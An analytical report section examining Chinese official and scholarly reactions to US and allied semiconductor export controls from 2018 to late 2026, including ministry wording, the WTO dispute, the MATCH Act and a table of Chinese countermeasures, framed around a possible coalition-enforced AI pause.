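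Guo made no threat when he used his most dramatic phrase. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a congressional hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Hours later Guo told reporters that abusing export controls and creating a "technological iron curtain" were "unpopular", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The phrase made headlines, but the commerce ministry had given a more serious warning in a drier statement two weeks earlier.

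### How often the ministries say "containment"

In the English versions, none of the eleven replies accuses the United States of containing China. Chinese commentators say it readily. Four pieces from 2026 use "contain" or "containment" six times between them:

- People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) uses it once, about American pressure on allies.
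- Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, a Global Times article, uses it three times.
- Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, spoke of "technological containment" to Global Times on the day of the ministries' November replies.
- Researchers at four government-affiliated institutes wrote of "comprehensive containment" in a paper on China's own technology exports, according to Sinica Podcast's *Trivium Weekly Recap*.

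Four pieces are too few to show how common the word is in commentary, but the same contrast appears within single articles. One Global Times report quoted Guo on suppression and Chen Hong on containment. The People's Daily Online writer made the containment charge himself, then quoted a reply by Guo that did not include it.

The foreign ministry does use the word "contain" on other subjects. In October 2022 Mao didn't use it when asked about chips, but in her next answer, about a UN vote on Xinjiang, she said that attempts to "suppress and contain China" would fail. Qin used it five months later about American policy as a whole, and Xi applied it to technology restrictions at the San Francisco summit, according to China's readout. The ministries may prefer a narrower word for individual controls because they usually end by asking Washington to undo something specific. If so, the absence of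 "contain" is better evidence of what they want from the United States than of what they believe.

The count is less certain because English translations differ. In October 2022 Mao accused Washington of trying to "block and hobble" Chinese companies, according to the ministry's translation, or to "block and suppress" them, according to The Independent. In April 2023 Qin told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once "brutally contained" Japan's chip industry, according to China's Foreign Ministry. Global Times (2023) uses "suppress" in its version of the sentence. In November 2026 Guo said that Washington "unreasonably suppresses" China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times, or that it was trying to "go after" them, according to People's Daily Online. The Chinese word was probably *daya* each time.

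Even a count in Chinese would need care, because *ezhi* (遏制) is also an ordinary verb that doesn't always imply an attempt to stop a country's rise. In June 2026 Guo used it to defend China's own export controls on Japanese organisations, which he said were meant to *ezhi* Japan's "neo-militarist" ambitions. The bilingual report in Global Times translates it as "curbing".

### Who speaks for what

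On chips, the foreign ministry accused Washington of suppression in five of its six replies in the table, if one accepts the press translation of Mao's, while the commerce ministry did so in none of its five. This is only a tendency, because the commerce ministry twice accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies when it objected to the federal ban on their AI products. The foreign ministry also uses similar language about trade measures that withhold nothing from China. In December 2025 its spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of groundlessly holding back Chinese industries with planned chip tariffs, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. arbitrary tariff levies, suppressing industries*.

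The commerce ministry focuses more on rules and their effects on business. In December 2024 it listed what the new controls covered, including chipmaking equipment, memory chips and 136 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List, and complained that the controls disrupted trade with third countries. The next day Lin told reporters that China had lodged "solemn representations", a formal diplomatic protest, over the malicious suppression of its technological progress.

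The commerce ministry's accusations also vary with the measure. In September 2025, after the United States added Chinese companies to the Entity List, the ministry accused Washington of bullying (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*). When Washington listed more companies in October, the ministry complained of long-arm jurisdiction. It described the targets as "including Chinese enterprises", so it apparently also meant companies elsewhere.

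The commerce ministry also administers China's own export controls, which makes its threats more informative than the foreign ministry's. In June 2026 it put the Japanese organisations on China's control list. When reporters asked Guo about the listing, he referred them to the authorities' announcement before explaining the political purpose. In December 2024 the commerce ministry announced restrictions on the same day as Lin's protest, according to WorldECR (2024). So when it said "countermeasures" in November 2026 and the foreign ministry said only "necessary measures", the commerce ministry's wording was the better guide to how China would respond.

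China's commerce ministry sometimes objects before Washington has acted. Its *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)* records a reporter asking, four days before the December 2024 controls, about rumours that as many as 200 Chinese chip companies would face restrictions. The ministry's spokesman said that China firmly opposed such measures. In April 2026 the ministry responded to the MATCH Act when only a House committee had passed the bill. A coalition that discussed a pause in public could therefore expect objections well before it withheld any chips.

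The foreign ministry's record depends partly on what reporters ask. On 23 November 2026, a reporter mentioned Trump's wish to sell China only less advanced chips and asked whether Beijing was negotiating to buy them. Guo replied that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times, but he did not reject the chips. He may have been leaving the matter to the commerce ministry, or Beijing may not have decided what it wanted.

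### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

The commerce ministry has also made a legal claim against the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 12 December 2022 China requested consultations with the United States (case DS615) over the controls on advanced chips, supercomputer parts, chipmaking equipment, and related services and technologies. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, summarises the claim.

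China said the controls appeared to break WTO agreements on goods, services, investment and intellectual property. The goods provisions it cited included Article I:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which requires each member to give every other member the best terms it gives anyone. This fits China's complaint because the US required licences for chips going to China but not for the same chips going to many other countries. China also cited Article X:1, which requires governments to publish their trade rules promptly.

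China argued more broadly that the United States had stretched "national security" too far (Kanth 2022, *Trade*). The commerce ministry called the WTO case a necessary way to defend China's legitimate interests (Inquirer, *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*).

In response to China's WTO case, Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative, said the controls concerned national security, for which the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" (PC Gamer, *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*). The GATT's security exception lets a member take certain actions that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. The United States says each government decides for itself when to use the exception. If that is right, no WTO panel can rule on China's allegation that the American security claim is a pretext.

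The US Trade Representative still listed the case as "pending" in January 2026, but a ruling wasn't necessarily close, because consultations are only the first step in a WTO dispute. Even a ruling in China's favor might not have changed much. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block the result by appealing.

A coalition enforcing a pause would probably rely on the security exception too. China could then file much the same complaint, with as little prospect of a binding ruling. The WTO case is therefore better evidence of how Beijing argues than that a court might settle the dispute.

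### Japan and the Netherlands

In spring 2023, days after Tokyo announced plans to restrict exports of some chipmaking equipment, Japanese Foreign Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi visited Beijing. His Chinese counterpart, Qin Gang, told him that the United States had once bullied Japan's chip industry and was now doing the same to China. Qin was presumably referring to the 1980s, when Washington pressed Japan to accept limits on its chip trade. He said Japan still felt the pain and "should not help a villain do evil".

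DW's *Japan and China's foreign ministers discuss disputes* (2023) reports that Qin called Japan Washington's "minion". The word probably translates the idiom 为虎作伥, about the ghost of a tiger's victim that helps the tiger find more people to eat. The idiom implies that the United States has already hurt Japan and that Japan is still at fault for helping. Hayashi disagreed, telling reporters that the restrictions followed international rules and were not aimed at any particular country.

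China has recently been gentler with the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, and the Dutch government limits what ASML can sell to China. When the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited in July 2026, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao called for secure chip supply chains and wider market access (Li, 2026, *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*).

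In November Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, that China valued the Netherlands as a "gateway" to Europe. *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (Global Times, 2026), which reported the meeting, also cited Chinese experts who blamed the earlier chip disputes on American influence. This explanation allows the Dutch to change their policy without admitting that they wronged China, and Beijing to welcome them back without appearing to forgive an offence.

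The Dutch and Chinese ministers agreed on the *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The declaration reaffirms the importance of consultations on export controls, which suggests that Beijing will discuss controls with a government that imposes them. The ministers also welcomed further exchange on AI safety. Any coalition that wanted to withhold chipmaking machines would need the Dutch, so these talks could be useful to the coalition, but Beijing could also use them to argue against the Dutch joining.

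### The MATCH Act and what Europeans object to

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would leave the Dutch less discretion. Washington would have 150 days to assess whether its allies had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the US Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

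In its April reply, the commerce ministry warned that the bill would severely disrupt the economic and trade order and the chip supply chain. It said China would follow the bill's progress, assess its effects and take necessary measures to protect Chinese companies. In the reported statement, the ministry did not appeal to the Dutch or the Japanese, or warn them against complying.

By late November the Dutch were making much of the same argument as Beijing. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it" and tried to keep the bill out of the annual US defence legislation. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". The People's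 Daily Online article quoted him and accused Washington of trying to dictate the policy choices of sovereign states.

The European objection is narrower than the Chinese one. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, asked for a say in the controls, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also offered to deepen cooperation with Washington on an equal footing. Chen reported in Global Times that Šefčovič said the EU shared the goal of keeping advanced technology from being misused and had already acted on it. Neither People's Daily Online nor Xinhua quoted him on the shared goal, although Xinhua reported his claim that Europe's own controls were effective.

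The Dutch also have money at stake. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, according to Chen, and the company expected about 20 percent in 2026. A coalition that let its members agree on the controls would meet Šefčovič's objection, but ASML would still lose sales to China.

### Long-arm jurisdiction and countries that joined freely

The charge of long-arm jurisdiction applies most strongly to the rule of November 2026. Washington itself imposed the licence requirements for the five countries, which include Singapore and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that dealers there would pass chips on to China. Certain shipments to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Chen Hong told Global Times that the exemption showed commercial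 interests had played a part in the decision. Another possible reason is that Washington can supervise American companies more easily.

Both ministries said that Washington was interfering in China's normal trade with other countries. Neither criticised the five governments in its reported statement or asked them to resist the rule. The ministries treated the five as fellow victims without saying whether those governments saw themselves that way.

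Beijing has also created a legal basis for responding to such rules. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign jurisdiction that violates international law and harms China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to People's Daily Online. The commerce ministry named the same interests in its November warning and may have been alluding to the regulations, but officials use the phrase so often that the overlap may be a coincidence.

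In public statements, Beijing mostly describes American partners as countries under US pressure, but it blames a partner more directly when it adopts its own controls, as Japan did. This description is partly accurate, since Washington does press its allies and the MATCH Act would do so openly. It is also useful to Beijing, because a government that Washington has forced to go along still has a reason to change sides.

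It would be harder to say that countries had been coerced if they had joined a coalition by choice. In November 2026, a reporter asked Mao Ning about reports that the United States and nine other countries had signed an agreement on AI supply chains. According to Global Times, she said that AI was a shared asset of humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings". Its account of her answer does not mention coercion.

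That objection would apply to a coalition-enforced pause even if every member had joined freely. The coalition could answer it by offering China membership on equal terms. If China refused, a member that withheld chips or machines could expect Beijing to hold it responsible for its own decision, as Qin did with Japan.

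## Chinese strategic writing and the American statements it cites

China's ministries condemn the chip controls but say little about why Washington imposes them or how China should adapt. Scholars at Chinese universities and state think tanks write about both. Most of the scholars whose work English-language newsletters have translated agree that the United States wants to hold China back, but they disagree about how dangerous that is and what China should do about it. Some of the best evidence for this view of American motives comes from statements by American officials.

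### Primacy under any president

On 14 October 2022, a week after Washington introduced the controls on advanced chips, researchers at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, an influential think tank, commented on President Biden's new National Security Strategy. Su Liuqiang said Biden had largely inherited the strategic vision of the previous two administrations, and the aim was still to preserve American hegemony. Wang Zhongmei, who directed the think tank's economics institute, said Washington wanted to curb key Chinese industries and limit China's standing in the regional economy. Both comments appear in *Chinese Think Tanks on US Chip Policy*, a collection of translations from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

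Chinese strategic writers reason that if the United States wants to remain the strongest power, and advanced technology decides which country is strongest, no president has much reason to drop the export controls while China is catching up.

Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University in Shanghai gave a more psychological explanation. Shen is a professor with almost two million followers on the social network Weibo, and Mo was a doctoral candidate. In a report they apparently finished in September 2022, just before the October controls, they argued that chips were one of the few areas where Washington could still hurt China economically. They wrote that each new control relieves American anxiety about China for a while, until the anxiety builds up again and policymakers impose another.

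Washington kept adding controls under presidents of both parties, which fits the primacy argument. But President Trump also began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which the argument has a harder time explaining. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says that China's restrictions on rare earths had "spooked" Washington into a "tech détente". Someone who believes the primacy argument could accept this and say that the Americans had the same aim but could no longer pursue it without too much harm to themselves. But the argument would then fit anything Washington does, because its supporters could take tighter controls as proof of hostility and looser ones as proof of weakness.

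Shen and Mo also wrongly predicted that America's allies would put their own interests first, noting that Japan had resisted American pressure to stop Nikon from selling chipmaking machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls about six months later. If Chinese analysts underestimated that coalition, they could also underestimate one that threatened to withhold chips to enforce an AI pause.

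### The lesson of ZTE

Other writers focus less on American intentions than on American capabilities. In July 2018, three months after Washington banned American sales to ZTE, the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies that China could not easily replace, seven of which directly concerned semiconductors. That November, Tan Tieniu, then deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the standing committee of China's legislature that the ban had shown why China needed core technologies of its own. He said China should learn its lesson about importing chips and basic software and avoid "repeating this disaster".

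*China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats the series and the speech as evidence that the ZTE ban led China's leaders, who had wanted a strong chip industry for economic reasons, to want one for national security too.

Tan's argument holds even if the Americans mean no harm. Washington had brought one of China's largest technology companies close to bankruptcy within months. It could do the same to another whatever it promised, so China is safe only if it can make what it needs. Even if Beijing believed a coalition's promise to restore chip sales after a pause, China would still depend on the countries that had just cut it off.

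In the passage that CSIS quotes, Tan doesn't mention why Washington acted against ZTE. The company had illegally sold equipment containing American technology to Iran, pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine. It then broke the terms of its settlement and made false statements to the US government. ZTE could have kept its suppliers by obeying the settlement, but Chinese buyers had no such option under the country-wide rules of October 2022.

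Self-reliance is also much harder than it sounds, because a factory needs a full set of machines to produce any advanced chips. A Chinese company that masters one machine gains very little until others master the rest. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, partly accepts this in *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025). He thinks China's engineers now rival those of the United States, Europe and Japan, but that the country still lacks original, foundational innovation.

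He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, was more confident in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War*, an article for *Beijing Cultural Review* in January 2025. He (2025) argues that China should build a competitive edge in older kinds of chip while it keeps developing advanced ones, and that if it does, catching up is "only a matter of time". The plan has some merit, since cars and many other products use older chips and China invests far more in them than anyone else. But an edge in older chips would bring in money and leverage long before it helped anyone train a frontier model.

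### The controls as protection for Chinese chipmakers

Shen and Mo thought that the controls would eventually help China. Chinese companies already made many of the restricted products, but customers preferred the American versions because they were better. When Washington banned the American versions, it removed competition that Beijing had left in the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers would then sell more and could spend more on research. Shen and Mo admitted that the controls created real obstacles in the short term, but they argued that such controls succeed only if the target country gives up, and that China would not give up.

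Some evidence supports them. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* calls the results of the controls mixed. They have limited China's access to chipmaking equipment, but China is investing more in advanced chips, and American firms are losing market share. By 2026 a Chinese developer had released a model that may rival one of Anthropic's best models at cybersecurity, and had reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips, according to *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

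A protected market can also protect bad companies. In its report on China's chip strategy, CSIS points out that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their industries partly by making firms compete for foreign customers, who demanded better products. The controls drove some of those customers away from Chinese suppliers, including Apple, which cancelled a planned order of memory chips from YMTC. Money and political will had not been enough even before the controls. In the first eight months of 2022, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, compared with 1,397 in all of 2020. In November 2026, Tencent warned that new American restrictions would delay its models, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet good enough for everyone.

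### Keeping pace without panic

Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that China should not try to make everything at home. His September 2025 article appears in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, from Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese scholars. Huang thinks China is weak at original breakthroughs but very good at turning them into products and selling them widely. He therefore thinks China should keep roughly level with the United States in the most urgent areas instead of trying to crush it. He wants the state to put less effort into basic research and more into creating demand for useful AI. Because selling products widely requires open markets, he says, China should resist "technological nationalism" and the pursuit of full autonomy.

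This is a fairly direct challenge to the policy of self-reliance. Although Huang is moderate about what China should do, he describes American aims more harshly than the ministries do. He says the White House seeks indisputable global dominance in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and that Washington wants to make AI a new kind of "colonial" tool by controlling the chips and models that other countries need.

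Shen and Mo also urged composure and patience, but they wanted Beijing to develop sharper countermeasures and to use access to the Chinese market as a weapon when necessary. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, is relaxed about containment. In an April 2025 speech, translated in *China's AI Moment*, he said that the "American Empire" was already losing power and that the possible loss of factories to cheaper countries was a more serious problem than American containment.

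Di returned to the rivalry that September in *China's AI Strategy*, where he compares the American pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, to a Daoist search for immortality. He says Americans fear that China will reach AGI first and hope to win the whole competition by getting there before it. He thinks China should concentrate on practical uses and get as many countries as possible to adopt its cheap, open models, even at a loss. Someone who thinks this way has less reason to want a frontier pause, since he doubts that frontier AI will decide the contest. He could also attribute an American proposal for a pause to the fear that China will reach AGI first.

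### How representative these writers are

Censorship makes Chinese writers' agreement about American motives hard to interpret. A Chinese scholar would take a risk by writing that the controls were a reasonable response to China's military build-up, and so would an editor by publishing it. We should therefore expect published writers to accuse Washington of containment whether or not they all believe it. We can learn more from their disagreements about what China should do, because the authorities evidently tolerate them.

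The view that China must escape its chokepoints best represents official thinking, because it is official policy. In July 2020 China's cabinet issued a plan that offered chip companies tax breaks and other support, and treated imports of foreign equipment as a temporary necessity. The state press also repeats the primacy argument. In its editorial *Facing the Dark Skies and Mountainous Terrain of American Technological Hegemony* (28 October 2022), Global Times accused Washington of trying to "weaken or even eliminate" China's high-end chip industry. In *Say no to tech hegemony*, an article for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Lan (2022) called the new controls a huge gambit for economic supremacy.

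Huang's rejection of full autonomy is probably the least representative of these positions, though it shows that a mainland academic can question the policy in print. Di often talks to officials at the planning agency and the foreign ministry, so he has a chance to influence them, but they may not share his opinions.

Foreign readers also see only a selection of Chinese writing. Translators tend to choose articles that will interest their subscribers, which favors accounts that welcome America's decline over familiar calls for innovation. Chinese institutions alter some of what foreigners read, too. In November 2018 Xi Jinping said that unilateralism and protectionism were forcing China onto the road of self-reliance. According to CSIS, state news outlets removed every use of "self-reliance" from their international editions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) describes two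 omissions and a mistranslation in the suggested English version of a chip-industry text, which made it seem calmer than the Chinese.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Chinese writers who want proof of American intentions can quote Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the October controls, he told a conference on emerging technology in Washington that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. He said that for the most fundamental ones, including the best processors and memory, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

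That November, Lamb (2022), a commentator writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, discussed the speech alongside Biden's National Security Strategy, which he called a "recipe for global disorder".

Sullivan did not name China in that passage. He spoke of "competitors", and his next example was Russia, whose army he said was using chips from dishwashers after Western governments cut off supplies. But elsewhere in the speech he described a competitor, almost certainly not Russia, that was determined to overtake American technological leadership and willing to spend almost without limit to do so.

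The Russian example may worry a Chinese reader more than the famous sentence. Sullivan said it had shown that export controls could not only prevent harm but also be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries, and could "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". He was talking about military harm to a country that had invaded its neighbour, but three weeks later Washington applied some very strict controls to China, which had made no such invasion.

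The October rules closely followed the logic of the speech. American officials used to raise the limits on what China could buy every few years as technology improved, which let Chinese companies advance while staying behind. The Biden administration intended to keep the limits fixed, so the gap would grow as everyone else's chips got better. CSIS adds that the rules reduced what China's leading chipmakers could do and set several of them back by years. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step".

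Some Americans immediately anticipated Beijing's reaction. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"* warned that Beijing would find an explicit attempt to freeze Chinese chipmaking at a set level deeply provocative.

### The small yard

Sullivan gave a narrower account on 27 April 2023, seven weeks after Xi accused Western countries of containing China. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he said the United States was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, 2023). He said the restrictions covered a narrow slice of technology, would stay focused on what "could tilt the military balance", and were "not, as Beijing says, a 'technology blockade'". He added that trade between the two countries had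 set a record the previous year.

Sullivan's 2022 and 2023 speeches are compatible. In 2022 he described how far ahead Washington wanted to stay in the technologies it restricted, and in 2023 he described how few of them there would be. But they include the chips used to train AI, which have a very wide range of civilian uses, so even a short list of restricted goods can do a lot of damage to an economy.

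After Jake Sullivan left office, an interviewer asked him about the 2022 sentence (Schneider, *Jake Sullivan*). He didn't disown it, but said the administration had not cut China off altogether because it feared retaliation, wanted to separate technologies that mattered for security from ordinary commercial ones, and needed the support of allies and American companies.

Sullivan (2026) stated the broader aim most clearly in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He says that advanced chips provide the computing power for a lasting lead in AI, which would speed up progress in "virtually every other domain of science and military power". He still rejects full decoupling from China and says that the point of the contest is not simply to beat it. But the essay is better evidence for the Chinese accusation than his 2022 sentence about a large lead in chips, because it extends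 the lead to nearly every other field.

### "Addicted to the American technology stack"

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, described almost the opposite policy on CNBC on 15 July 2025, when Nvidia was about to resume sales of its H20 chip to China. He said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and software on which they build their products. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) reports that he called the H20 America's "fourth best" chip. According to Quartz, he also said China was quite capable of building its own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead and keep China buying American ones.

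Lutnick wanted to sell China chips to keep Chinese chipmakers from taking over the Chinese market, which isn't containment by denying China chips. His position is closer to an American endorsement of Shen and Mo, who had written three years earlier that a ban would hand those chipmakers the market. He also helped Tan's side by confirming that Washington saw some benefit in Chinese dependence.

Lutnick was defending the sales to an American audience, so he had a reason to make the chip sound poor and the strategy sound cunning. "Addicted" was a particularly bad choice of word because people in China remember the opium trade. Some senior Chinese leaders found his words "insulting", according to the Financial Times as cited in OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, and the authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

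He has kept the same goal but states it more politely. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) reports that in September 2026, at an event for the G20 group of large economies, he called making the American technology stack successful around the world an "incredibly important part of my portfolio". So he wants other countries, as well as China, to rely on American technology.

### Whether the charge of containment is accurate

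American aims widened. Washington banned sales to ZTE because the company had broken a settlement. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts that Washington first justified its measures against Huawei as protecting the security of 5G phone networks, then extended its concern to the company's chip design and manufacturing, including smartphone chips.

CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) says the October 2022 rules were meant to target China's military AI. But CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing among the administration's goals, without limiting this to military systems. *United States Announces Export Controls* shows that the rules also affected civilian developers, because every high-end chip had some connection to the United States and China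 had no equivalent.

The American reply is that nobody can separate military from civilian uses. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing military targets, and officials in Washington can't check what a Chinese company does with them after delivery. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies share technology with the armed forces. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* says this policy has made it increasingly difficult to tell the two uses apart. Sullivan goes further in his 2026 essay, saying China has no meaningful separation between them. If he is right, banning sales only to the Chinese military would achieve little, and Washington would have to restrict sales to the whole country to keep chips from the army.

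This is a good argument, and it would justify a broad rule even if a government had no wish to slow China's economy, but it doesn't show that the United States had no such wish. Officials who wanted only to weaken China's army would have regretted the damage to civilian AI as a side effect, whereas Sullivan describes a lead across science as one of the benefits.

The trade that Washington left alone is better evidence against the charge. China imported more than $350 billion worth of semiconductors in 2020, more than it spent on foreign oil. CSIS thinks losing all foreign chips and chip technology would have been "economically apocalyptic". A government determined to stop China's rise would at least have been tempted to cut them off. The Biden administration allowed most of the trade to continue, and Sullivan rejected advice to restrict older chips as well. But he told Schneider that fear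 of retaliation was one of his reasons, so some of this restraint was caution.

American officials also deny that they pushed China into self-reliance. Sullivan says Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before Washington considered the controls, and China's plans from 2014 and 2015 support his claim. In April 2020 Xi also said that China must "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. This makes Beijing's complaints about weaponised trade look hypocritical, but they can still be right about what the United States is doing.

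Chinese writers who describe a single American strategy miss how much Americans disagree about it. Days after Lutnick's interview, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, objected to the H20 sales because the chip was much better than anything Chinese firms were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). Sullivan says that relaxing the controls means voluntarily giving up a decisive advantage. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* recommends controlling a smaller, more clearly defined set of technologies, limited to those that are genuinely sensitive. The AEI article expresses doubt that export controls can solve the problem at all, now that China can reportedly train strong models on its own chips.

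Most of these people want the US to stay ahead of China but disagree about how. Moolenaar wants to withhold the chips and Lutnick wants to sell them, but both want China to remain behind. The Asia Society proposal also aims to sustain American advantages. Su was therefore largely right that the basic aim stays the same from one president to the next, though he and his colleagues made the policy sound more coherent than it has been.

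The charge of containment is accurate in a narrow sense. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's advanced chipmaking and AI, including their civilian uses, though less consistently under Trump. The evidence does not show that it has tried to stop China's rise as a whole.

How much the difference matters depends on how important AI becomes. China could fall behind in an ordinary industry and keep rising. But if Sullivan is right that AI will speed up nearly all of science and military technology, holding a country back in AI also holds it back in most of what a rising power wants. People who call for a pause on frontier AI usually think it is at least that powerful, so they would struggle to persuade Beijing that withholding the chips for it is a limited measure.

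## Whether Beijing's warnings were followed by action

A coalition that withheld chips from China would probably get a warning from Beijing within days. China's commerce and foreign ministries have warned Washington over most of its chip controls since 2018, and about half the time China then took a visible step in return. How strongly a warning was worded has been a poor predictor of whether China would act. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying some American chips that Washington was willing to sell, which complicates its complaint about being denied American chips.

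### Eleven controls and what China did next

The table pairs each of eleven American or allied chip controls with the first Chinese step that observers widely took as a reply, and gives the number of days between the two announcements. It leaves out the April 2025 ban on H20 sales. Both governments were acting every few days in a tariff fight at the time, so nobody can match a particular Chinese step to the ban.

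| Control | Warning | Chinese step | Days | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2018, ban on sales to ZTE | Necessary measures | None | – | Washington lifted the ban in July |
| 15 May 2019, Huawei on the Entity List | All necessary measures | Announces an "unreliable entity list" | 16 | Rules in 2020, first names in 2023 |
| 15 May 2020, wider Huawei controls | All necessary measures | None | – | – |
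| 7 October 2022, advanced chips and equipment | None | Complaint at the World Trade Organization | 66 | Still pending in January 2026 |
| 30 June 2023, Dutch equipment limits | Would protect its interests | Export licences for gallium and germanium | 3 | Still in force |
| 17 October 2023, Nvidia's modified chips | All necessary measures | Export licences for graphite | 3 | Still in force |
| 2 December 2024, memory and equipment | Firm actions | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 | Suspended, now until 27 January 2027 |
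| 13 January 2025, worldwide AI export limits | Resolute actions | None | – | Washington withdrew the rule in May 2025 |
| 29 September 2025, affiliates rule | Necessary measures | Sweeping rare-earth controls | 10 | Both suspended, now until 10 January 2027 |
| 31 May 2026, overseas subsidiaries | None | None | – | – |
| 16 November 2026, remote access | Countermeasures if the US persists | None by 4 December | – | – |

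The ministries promised some kind of response to nine of these controls. China acted within 16 days in five of those cases, including four of the six since 2023. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, described Beijing's strategy as "never striking first but always striking back", according to Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, but "always" is too strong given these counts.

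The 2019 step was also much weaker than it sounded. Two weeks after Washington blacklisted Huawei, the commerce ministry said it would draw up a list of "unreliable" foreign companies that cut off Chinese customers for non-commercial reasons. It did not publish the rules until September 2020. It named the first companies in February 2023, almost four years after the announcement. They were American arms makers, listed for selling weapons to Taiwan rather than for cutting off Chinese customers.

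China's later steps did more damage, partly because it had built better legal tools. An export control law took effect in December 2020. In 2023 China only required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, whatever country they were going to. Detailed regulations on dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024, and two days later the ministry banned sales of both minerals to the United States. The October 2025 controls went further and required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export some goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This requirement closely resembles the American rule on chips made abroad with American technology, which Beijing calls long-arm jurisdiction.

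Those controls got results quickly. Xi and Trump met in Busan 31 days after Washington issued the affiliates rule and agreed to suspend both the rule and the Chinese controls, most of which had not yet taken effect. China suspended its ban on mineral sales the following month.

### Why the delays are hard to interpret

China's treatment of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, isn't in the table because it's unclear what China was responding to. On 31 March 2023 the Chinese internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products, and on 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The review began 175 days after the American controls of October 2022, but on the same day that Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment. The regulator gave China's national security as its only reason.

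Officials gave the same reason for the gallium and graphite licences and for the rare-earth controls. If only declared responses count as countermeasures, the count falls well below five out of nine. Even for the December 2024 minerals ban, VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says only that it was "widely seen" as retaliation.

The speed of Beijing's response is also weak evidence of when it decided on a measure. The commerce ministry is unlikely to have written the October 2025 controls in ten days. It probably had them ready and waited for an occasion to announce them.

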